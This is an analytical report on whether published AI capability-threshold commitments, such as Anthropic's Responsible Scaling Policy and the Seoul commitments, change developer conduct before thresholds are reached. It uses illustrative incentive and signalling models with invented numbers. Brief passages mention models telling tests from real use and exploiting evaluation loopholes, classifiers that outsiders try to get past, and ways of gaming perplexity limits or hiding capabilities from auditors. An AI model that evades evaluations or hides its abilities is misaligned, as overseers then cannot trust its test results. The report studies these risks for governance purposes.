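# Whether Published Capability-Threshold Commitments Change What AI Developers Do Before They Reach the Threshold

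## What a threshold commitment asks of a developer before the threshold is reached

A capability-threshold commitment is an AI developer's published promise that, if one of its future models can do some stated dangerous thing, it will put stated safeguards in place before going further. The stated level of ability is the *capability threshold*. To judge whether a model has reached it, developers run *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. These vary a good deal in cost and in how much they prove, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The *trigger* for the promised safeguards is the finding that a model has reached the threshold, or that the developer can no longer rule this out. Developers collect these promises in a *safety framework*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues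 (2026) call them "if-then commitments" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey written with advice from experts in more than thirty countries.

Most developers are below at least one of their own thresholds at any given time, and some are a long way below. Whether a commitment changes what they do in the meantime is a separate question from whether they will keep it when they reach the threshold. It could change their conduct in several ways. A developer that expects to be bound by the commitment may prepare early or steer its models away from the threshold (a *direct incentive effect*). It may also behave more carefully because it wants outsiders to believe the commitment, or outsiders may change their own plans on hearing it (a *signalling effect*). A practice can spread because people come to see it as what a responsible developer does, whether or not a particular company has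 promised anything (a *norm effect*). Finally, some clauses apply whatever the model can do, and these *standing duties* can change conduct from the first day, even if no one is anticipating the threshold.

### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from METR, then called ARC Evals, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, gives the example of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols for making a bioweapon. The model's developer would need to ensure that no user could get such help and that no one could steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could run the model without the restrictions. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would hold the model back, even from its own staff. If it could not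 prevent the theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models of that kind until its security was strong enough to prevent theft.

METR thought a good policy would specify the dangerous capabilities that mark the threshold, the protections needed to go past it, the tests for detecting it, what the developer would do if the protections were not ready in time, and how outsiders could check all this. METR was also probably the first to argue that such a policy matters before the threshold is reached, because a developer writing one has to work out which tests are most urgent and which protective measures to plan for. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and described them as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves".

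Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page. The order doesn't mean much, since METR had already been consulting several parties and Anthropic credits METR with the framework.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also firms not generally seen as leaders in the field, such as Samsung Electronics and the Abu Dhabi company G42. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*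 (2025).

### The biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.) Version 2.2 sets a threshold called CBRN-3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The comparison is with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start.

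Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When version 2.2 took effect, the baseline for all its models was ASL-2. ASL-3 is compulsory for models that reach the CBRN-3 threshold. Testing has two stages. Anthropic first runs a low-effort check on whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed in full. "Notably" means either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines training computation with algorithmic improvements, or six months' worth of accumulated refinements. If a model meets neither condition, Anthropic doesn't have to test it further.

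Anthropic must fully assess any model above this level. It has to map how someone could misuse the model, and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills needed for that misuse. Its researchers must also try hard to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Finally, they make an informal forecast of how much the results would change with further training.

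This procedure puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which must show that the model is far enough below the threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that there may be a substantial period in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the danger cannot be ruled out. Anthropic may therefore have to act well before a model reaches the threshold, and sooner if its tests are poor.

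A company could hardly assemble the ASL-3 protections in the week after a bad test result. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the deployment and security measures as the company first built them. For deployment, separate classifier programs monitor what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Outside researchers can earn bounties for getting past them. Security includes more than a hundred controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the model weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems, so that copying something as large as the weights would take a long time. Under the policy, Anthropic expects ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

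If the safeguards are not ready in time, the policy allows stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap is adequate, Anthropic must withdraw the model or delete its weights. It must also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security is in place.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, without having determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began implementing ASL-3 even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it, because it expected a model in the near future to come closer. Anthropic therefore did costly work before its commitment required it. But this is the company's own account, and it covers only the last stretch before the threshold,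 when Anthropic thought the next release or so might qualify. It provides little evidence about a developer that expects to wait for years, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done about a model of that ability if it had never published a policy.

### Which duties wait for the trigger

The clauses of version 2.2 come into force at quite different moments.

| What Anthropic promises in version 2.2 | When the duty applies |
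|---|---|
| ASL-2 baseline: published model cards, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, security that stops most opportunistic attackers | From the first day |
| Routine capability tests | From the first day, with a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of refinements |
| A Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, an outside review of procedure about once a year | From the first day |
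| ASL-3 security met or nearly met, as an aim | When a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours |
| ASL-3 safeguards against weapons misuse, notice to the US government | When Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below CBRN-3 |
| A pause in training comparable or stronger models; in the last resort, withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights | After the trigger, while the required safeguards are missing |
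| ASL-4 safeguards, with contents still to be specified | When a model could substantially help a state weapons programme (CBRN-4) |

The software-task milestone sets an earlier, easier trigger to start preparation for a later one. Anthropic used to have another clause with a similar purpose, a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this clause in March 2025, saying that thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels and that the rule added needless complexity. It still promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches it. For a threshold still some distance away, that leaves the timing of the work almost entirely to the company.

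A developer that runs biology tests on a weak model twice a year may be anticipating the trigger or simply meeting a standing duty to test. An outside observer would see the same tests in both cases. The difference could show if the developer removed the clause that imposes the duty, because tests run to meet that duty would probably stop, however near the trigger was.

The Seoul commitments contain standing duties too. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), signatories undertake to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold, keep investing in their ability to assess risk, assign staff and resources to the job, and be open about how they carry it out. But the commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, they require little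 more than publishing a framework from a signatory whose best model trails the leaders. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a company could well choose to read the text more generously.

### A framework for developers far behind

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blank template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. Its "pre-frontier" measures apply immediately, while its "frontier" measures, which resemble the fuller commitments of a company like Anthropic, apply once the developer's models have caught up.

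The immediate duties take little effort. The company runs standard public benchmarks during development and before releasing a model. Some measure general ability in question-answering, mathematics and programming. Others are rough stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. The company sets its own cut-off for each test. For the dangerous skills, METR advises a cut-off significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, to compensate for the fact that simple benchmarks only approximate the capabilities that matter.

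The company must also publish its benchmark scores with each model release and forecast, from the way scores rise with training compute, how much more compute would take its models past the cut-offs. It periodically reports those forecasts to the chief executive and the rest of the organisation, and discusses its scores and estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. The stated purpose of the internal forecasts is to prepare the organisation, and they are about as direct a way as possible to keep it aware of a threshold that is still distant. Forecasting takes very little effort, but it doesn't oblige anyone to build a safeguard early.

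The frontier measures take effect as soon as any one of three things happens:

- a model reaches the cut-off on any of the general benchmarks;
- a model reaches the cut-off on any of the benchmarks for dangerous skills;
- the company trains a model specially on chemical or biological data.

From then on, the developer must test directly for the dangerous capabilities and get a third party's approval before training its leading models further. It must also halt development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities.

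METR offers the draft as an illustration and states in *Published company policies* that it is not a recommendation. The draft's example figures are also dated, since they describe the frontier of early 2024, with a few scores from OpenAI's later o1 model. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a freely downloadable model that matched o1 on a number of benchmarks, as Bengio and colleagues record. A developer can thus be well behind today's leaders and still be far past a threshold set in 2024. A framework that measures only how far a company is behind the frontier can leave the company thinking it has more time before it reaches a threshold than it does.

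### Two ways to be below a threshold

Some developers below a threshold are leaders that have not yet reached their higher thresholds, such as Anthropic in the summer of 2025, with ASL-3 in force and CBRN-4 still ahead. Nobody has built models that strong, so the company has to invent both the tests and the safeguards, and it cannot use anyone else's experience to predict when it will reach the threshold. Its *distance from the trigger*, the time it expects to pass before its models reach the threshold, might be one or two model generations, but that estimate could be far off.

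The other kind of developer is behind the frontier and can watch the leaders go first, so testing takes far less work. G42, which wrote its framework with METR and a second non-profit, SaferAI, begins with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below too, according to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Being behind also weakens the reason for strict safeguards, because others will usually have passed a threshold by the time a follower reaches it. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic meant this as an exception for unusual circumstances, but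 a company that is always behind could make the same argument at every threshold.

The two kinds of developer could therefore respond quite differently to the same commitment, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Most public evidence about how developers prepare before reaching a threshold concerns leaders.

A commitment may also affect companies that never made it. Anthropic says it hopes its policy will set an industry standard and serve as a prototype for others. If that works, a company with no framework might start testing for biological risk because its engineers have read how Anthropic does it. A study comparing companies with and without commitments would miss this effect. It would also make commitments look less effective, because the gap between the two groups would shrink as more companies followed Anthropic's example.

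### What would count as an effect

A commitment has an effect if the developer acts differently than it would have without the commitment. Compliance alone does not show this, because a company may have planned to run the promised tests anyway. A company that falls short of its promise may still do more than it otherwise would have. Compliance is also hard to establish at present. Bengio and colleagues describe the effectiveness of safety frameworks as uncertain, and note that there are few outside assessments of compliance because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. A commitment could also make testing worse, since a developer that dreads reaching the threshold might prefer tests that are unlikely to show it has been reached.

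Even if a developer behaves carefully below a threshold, there are at least four explanations besides the commitment to rule out. The most obvious is *selection*, since the developers that sign may be the ones that would have behaved carefully anyway. METR designed the idea for companies that already worried about safety, and the first adopter fits that description. More companies signed at Seoul, at the urging of two governments, but they all still did so voluntarily. Comparing one company's behavior before and after it signs helps somewhat, but a company may well sign just when its views on risk are changing.

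Since 2025, new law has made it much harder to tell whether voluntary commitments change what developers do. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, has signatories define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached. When a company covered by rules like these tests its models in 2026, its voluntary commitment may have had no effect on that decision. Evidence from September 2023 to early 2025 is easier to interpret, though companies that expected legislation might have acted early to shape it or prepare for it.

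Customer demand is another possible cause, particularly for security measures. Anthropic's ASL-2 baseline includes outside validation such as SOC 2, a common audit of how a firm protects data. Business buyers routinely ask software suppliers for that audit, so an AI company selling to them would have good reason to pass it even without a threshold commitment.

The hardest rival explanation to exclude is concern about the risk itself. People who think their next model might help someone make a weapon have a reason to build safeguards even without a published commitment. Their concern should also grow as the models improve, just as the direct incentive does, so both explanations predict a burst of work shortly before the threshold.

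## Theory: how the direct incentive weakens with distance from the trigger

A developer that expects a threshold commitment to bind it has a reason to prepare, but a loss several years away matters less to it than one a few months away. The loss may also never happen, because the developer's models may not reach the threshold or the company may rewrite the commitment first. The small model below, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how quickly these factors weaken the incentive to prepare.

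Let T be the number of years until the trigger. The value today of being ready for it is

V(T) = q · D · (s · δ)^T

Here q is the chance that the developer's models ever reach the threshold, and D is the loss from reaching it unprepared, for instance because the developer has to hold back a release or pause a training run while it builds the safeguards. Each year the clause has a chance s of surviving revision. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar received a year from now.

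In this example, q = 0.9, D = $500 million, s = 0.7, δ = 0.8, and the preparation costs $40 million. Each extra year of distance then cuts the value of being ready by 44%.

| Years to the trigger | Value today of being ready | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $252 million | Yes |
| 2 | $141 million | Yes |
| 3 | $79 million | Yes |
| 4 | $44 million | Barely |
| 5 | $25 million | No |
| 8 | $4 million | No |

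The break-even point is a little over four years. A developer eight years from the threshold would spend at most $4 million on preparing, even though it thinks it will probably reach the threshold and would lose $500 million by arriving unprepared.

A survival rate of 0.7 means that the clause has about an even chance of lasting two years. That is low, but it has some precedent. Within eighteen months of publishing its first policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. A discount factor of 0.8 is also low. It might suit a young company that could spend the money on computing power instead, but a large, established one would probably use a higher figure.

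The break-even distance depends much more on s than on D. Doubling D makes preparation worthwhile only about 1.2 years earlier. Raising s from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the break-even distance from 4.2 years to 7.4, and D would have to grow more than sixfold to have the same effect. For a developer far from the trigger, a clause that is hard to revise therefore creates a stronger incentive to prepare than one with a severe penalty.

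The model overstates the effect of commitments because it treats revision as random. The company revises its own policy, and it has the strongest motive to do so when it arrives at the threshold unprepared. Escape clauses also reduce D. METR suggested in 2023 that a policy could let a developer continue past its limits if the risk from rivals was unacceptably high and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. This would be embarrassing, but it would probably harm the developer less than a long pause.

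Nobody has published a good estimate of D. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. For a leading developer, $500 million could easily be too low. If the loss were $5 billion, the break-even distance in the model would be about eight years.

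### Lead time

Even when preparation is worth its cost, a developer may have reason to delay it. A developer that is three years from the trigger and needs six months to build its safeguards does better to wait, because it keeps its money for longer, learns more about the threat, and may see the clause removed in the meantime. The four-year figure is therefore an outer limit. When a developer responding only to the trigger would start depends on the lead time, meaning how long the safeguards take to build.

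If the safeguards take two years to build, the developer has to start at least two years before reaching the threshold. Being ready is then worth $141 million, so it spends the $40 million. That work takes place below the threshold and is a direct effect of the commitment. Anthropic's early work on ASL-3 fits this pattern, though concern about the risk would also explain it.

The direct incentive can fail for safeguards with very long lead times, which most need an early start. If a safeguard takes six years to build and costs $40 million, the developer must decide whether to start when being ready is worth only $14 million. It declines, and by the time the spending looks worthwhile, it is too late to finish. METR expected the most extreme capabilities to need such safeguards, which might depend on major advances in the basic science of AI safety and information security and take a long and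 unpredictable time. It suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely in such a case. That would make D far larger, and with D at $5 billion, the six-year project would be worth $139 million when the developer decides. But the pause would add to the incentive only if the developer believed it would keep to it.

A developer that is unsure when it will reach the trigger should prepare earlier than one that has a confident forecast with the same average. Suppose a developer thinks the trigger is equally likely to come in two years or in eight, an average of five. It would value readiness at about $73 million, nearly all of it from the chance that the trigger is two years away. A developer certain of five years would value readiness at $25 million. If safeguards take two years to build, the uncertain developer should begin now and accept that it may have spent the money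 six years too soon.

A developer that starts preparing too late can still catch up by delaying. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its alignment work and the security around its weights. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original date. The delay still suggests that a leading developer's security can fall behind its own training schedule, even after years of published security commitments.

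### Distance in time and distance in capability

T is measured in years, and a developer whose models are much weaker than the leaders' can still be only months from the trigger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the Chinese laboratories, which make many of the strongest models with freely downloadable weights, are about six to seven months behind American ones. The gap would be about thirteen to fourteen months if they could not build on American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models or adopting methods American laboratories have already shown to work.

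Suppose a leading developer reaches some threshold today. In the model, being ready is worth about $330 million to a follower six and a half months behind and still about $234 million to one thirteen and a half months behind, so both should be preparing. If the safeguards take two years to build, the closer follower should have started about a year and a half before the leader reached the threshold, when no AI model had reached it. A follower can save on testing by watching the leaders, as G42's framework allows, but it cannot wait for the leader's result before starting on slow safeguards.

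Some companies choose to stay just behind the leader. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that its own models would be three or six months behind OpenAI's. Windows Central's *What is the perfect AI?* quotes him describing the strategy as playing "a very tight second", which would reduce development costs. A company with that plan is only slightly further from the trigger than the leader.

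Leaders and followers differ in their direct incentive only for thresholds that the leaders are about to reach. If the leaders are five years from a threshold, a follower six months behind them is five and a half years from it, and the direct incentive is weak for both. The lag may also vary by skill. A laboratory that is six months behind overall could be further behind in biology, or ahead if it trains on specialised data.

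Gaps in capability are an unreliable guide to gaps in time because progress changes speed. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and published in November 2026, gives the company's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. There was then little change until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and a huge improvement from there to GPT-6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Anyone who had drawn a line through the flat years would have expected that score to be a long way off. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz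 doubts.)

Computing power has the same weakness as a guide to how far away the trigger is. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because algorithms had improved faster than the amount of computing had grown. A company that converts the compute forecast in METR's pre-frontier template into years, without allowing for better algorithms, will think the trigger is further away than it is. If it believes it has five years when it has two, it will see no reason to start on safeguards that it should begin at once.

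### Avoiding the trigger

A developer can also reduce its expected loss by delaying the finding that it has reached the threshold, much as some firms stay small to avoid rules that apply to larger ones. In the model, delaying the trigger by a year is worth 44% of V(T), which is $111 million for a developer one year away, $11 million at five years, and less than $2 million at eight. The incentive to delay therefore falls with distance at the same rate as the incentive to prepare.

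The incentive to delay finding that a model has reached the threshold is most dangerous in a developer that has waited too long to prepare. Suppose the trigger is one year away and the safeguards take two years. The developer cannot be ready in time, but if it can delay the finding by a year, it can finish the safeguards, spending $40 million to avoid a loss it values at $252 million. A commitment that would have made this developer prepare two years before the trigger now gives it a reason to hope that its tests find nothing.

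Testing less, or with less effort, is the easiest way for a developer to delay finding that a model has reached the threshold. How well this works depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a policy takes effect only when a test shows the dangerous ability, a developer can avoid triggering it by not testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on the company, so a missing or weak test would count against it. But the company also judges whether it has met that burden, so it still has a motive to read ambiguous results favourably.

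Test results leave plenty of ambiguity for a developer to exploit. METR warned in 2023 that the young science of evaluations might not produce tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms, and a developer that wants to avoid the trigger can dismiss a real warning as a false alarm. The tests have since become harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A low score may then mean only that the model recognised the test, and a company that wants a low score has little reason to investigate.

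The behaviour of leading companies in 2025 is evidence against this worry. When tests could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, several companies took the cautious course and released the models with extra safeguards. But they had those safeguards ready, which made caution much easier. A company without them would have faced a long delay on the same evidence, so its choice would be stronger evidence of whether the incentive distorts judgement.

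### Progress that the measure misses

A developer may also become more capable in ways that the measure does not register. The main dispute over Pachocki's November 2026 proposal was about this possibility. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal is a threshold commitment in the sense used here, with a perplexity score as the threshold and better monitoring as the safeguard.

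Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because developers can track it without first guessing which dangerous skill will appear next. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would arrive at which score. He expects more transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. A perplexity score also leaves less room for generous interpretation than a biology test does. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, so a developer could not yet tell how far it was from the trigger. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

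The measure covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company that pretraining loss (the same quantity as log-perplexity) does not depend on this later stage. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability on which higher is better.

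| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

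Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic trains models on thousands of artificial tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit would do harm before anyone reached it, because developers approaching it would shift effort to the less safe method.

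A laboratory could also manipulate the number directly. Kaplan argues that changes to training could worsen the loss at almost no cost without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle with an unusual way of splitting text into tokens or a training objective other than predicting the next one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

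Developers might also stockpile progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's point that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused improvements an overhang, and warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed or the company chose to break it. The less likely a limit is to survive, the more the stockpile is worth and the less safeguards are worth, so a weak commitment could shift a developer's effort from safeguards to stockpiling.

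All of this is prediction, since no laboratory has yet worked under a perplexity limit. It would also be hard to confirm afterwards, because laboratories that did more reinforcement learning under a limit might only be continuing an existing trend. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, even though there was no limit on pretraining then.

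Kaplan's objection is also strongest against a limit on perplexity alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki himself acknowledged that the measure doesn't count advances outside pretraining, and OpenAI later described perplexity as "used alongside other evaluations". Kaplan would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would capture much of what perplexity misses, because gains from reinforcement learning would count towards the limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the perplexity limit, even as a first step without Kaplan's additions, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe.

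## Theory: how an announcement could act through signals and norms

A published commitment can affect a developer's conduct however far away the threshold is. A developer eight years from the threshold has little direct reason to prepare for it, but job applicants, investors, customers, regulators and rivals can read the commitment as soon as it is published. They may treat the developer differently because of it, and the developer may change its conduct to influence them.

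### What makes a signal informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard account of costly signals, using employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The less productive workers don't, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. The employer can therefore tell from education how productive every applicant is.

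This works only because education costs the better workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also describes a case in which everyone buys education because employers assume that anyone without it is unproductive. If half the applicants are unproductive and the employer pays 1.5 to the educated and 1 to the rest, both groups will buy up to half a unit of education. The employer then learns nothing from it, but anyone who went without would be paid less. Safety frameworks could end up like this, with every company publishing one because a company without one looks careless.

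Even a statement that takes no sacrifice to make can be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant, Sally, who would enjoy a demanding job only if she had the ability for it. Her employer can ask her whether she has it. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

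A careless AI developer usually wants to look careful too. For this reason, Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own. Recruitment may be a partial exception. A careless company might want to avoid hiring people who would resign publicly when they discovered how it worked, which gives it some reason to be honest with applicants.

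Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for governments to make their intentions believable. They can *sink costs*, by spending money immediately, for example to mobilise troops, or *tie their hands*, by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI, classing a public promise to test models as tying hands and investment in testing facilities as sinking costs.

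| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A promise to hold back an unprotected model |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing outside verification |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Safeguards that it builds before it needs them |

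A threshold commitment mainly ties the developer's hands. Writing and publishing it takes little effort or money, and the developer loses much only if it reaches the threshold unprepared.

### When a signature separates the careful from the careless

Suppose that being believed careful is worth B = $50 million to a developer, perhaps because hiring becomes easier. A careful developer would build the safeguards anyway, so signing costs it almost nothing. A careless one would have to spend more than $50 million to be ready and doesn't intend to. By signing, it exposes itself to an expected loss of V(T), the value today of being ready for a trigger T years away. It declines to sign only if V(T) is greater than B. The two are equal at

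T* = ln(q · D / B) / ln(1 / (s · δ))

With the same numbers as before (q = 0.9, D = $500 million, s = 0.7, δ = 0.8), T* is about 3.8 years. If the trigger is closer than that, only careful developers sign, so a signature shows that a developer is careful. Careless developers also sign when the trigger is further away. At eight years, for example, signing brings a careless developer a benefit of $50 million and an expected loss of only $4 million.

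Raising the reward for looking careful makes the signature less informative. If that reward, B, is $10 million, signing separates the two kinds of developer up to 6.6 years before the trigger. If B is $200 million, it does so only in the last 1.4 years, and above $450 million it never does. Making the clause harder to revise, so that its yearly chance of survival rises from 0.7 to 0.9, extends the 3.8-year period to 6.7 years.

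Even a perfectly informative signature may change nobody's conduct. Education in Spence's example sorts workers without making them more productive, and a signature that only careful developers will give is likewise pure selection. If preparing costs the careless developer $40 million, however, it signs at any distance from the trigger, because $50 million is more than $40 million, and it prepares once the trigger is close enough. Its signature no longer distinguishes it from a careful developer, but the commitment has changed what it does.

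A clause that is still in place two years before the trigger may be better evidence of a developer's care than the original signature, because a careless developer has more reason to delete it as the trigger approaches. A deletion is harder to interpret. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels because one company might find the strongest safeguards impossible to implement alone. A careless developer would want to revise its policy at about that point, but so would a careful one that had found its promise much harder to keep than it expected.

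### Staff, investors and reputation

The calculation so far assumes that a developer can revise its commitment for free, but staff might resign over a revision, or investors might lose confidence in the managers' other promises. Suppose these reactions would cost the developer $100 million. With a 30% chance of revision each year, a careless developer eight years from the trigger would expect to lose about $58 million by signing, almost all of it from the revision. That is more than B, so it would not sign. Any revision cost above about $92 million would keep careless developers from signing, however far they were from the trigger.

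But the 30% chance is based on revision being accidental. A calculating developer would keep the clause until just before the trigger and then delete it. Discounted over eight years, a 90% chance of paying $100 million at that point is equivalent to only $15 million today, so the careless developer signs after all.

The outsiders would also have to care more about the promise than about what they gain if the developer breaks it. Employees who own shares may be reluctant to punish a decision that makes the company more valuable, and investors may dislike a long pause more than a broken promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises the same doubt about governments, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefits.

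A developer's existing reputation is a better reason to take its distant promises seriously. Spence assumed senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, but leading AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so a broken promise about biological weapons could damage the credibility of their next promise about security. This risk should restrain a well-known leader more than an obscure follower, which has little reputation to lose. A signature from a developer far behind the frontier is therefore probably even weaker evidence than the developer's distance from the trigger implies.

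Research on international relations gives mixed support to tying hands. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But Fearon acknowledged that the logic doesn't seem to hold in every real case. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) showed that bluffing can be worthwhile when the same act both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilising an army does. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states rarely tie their hands, because they want to keep their flexibility.

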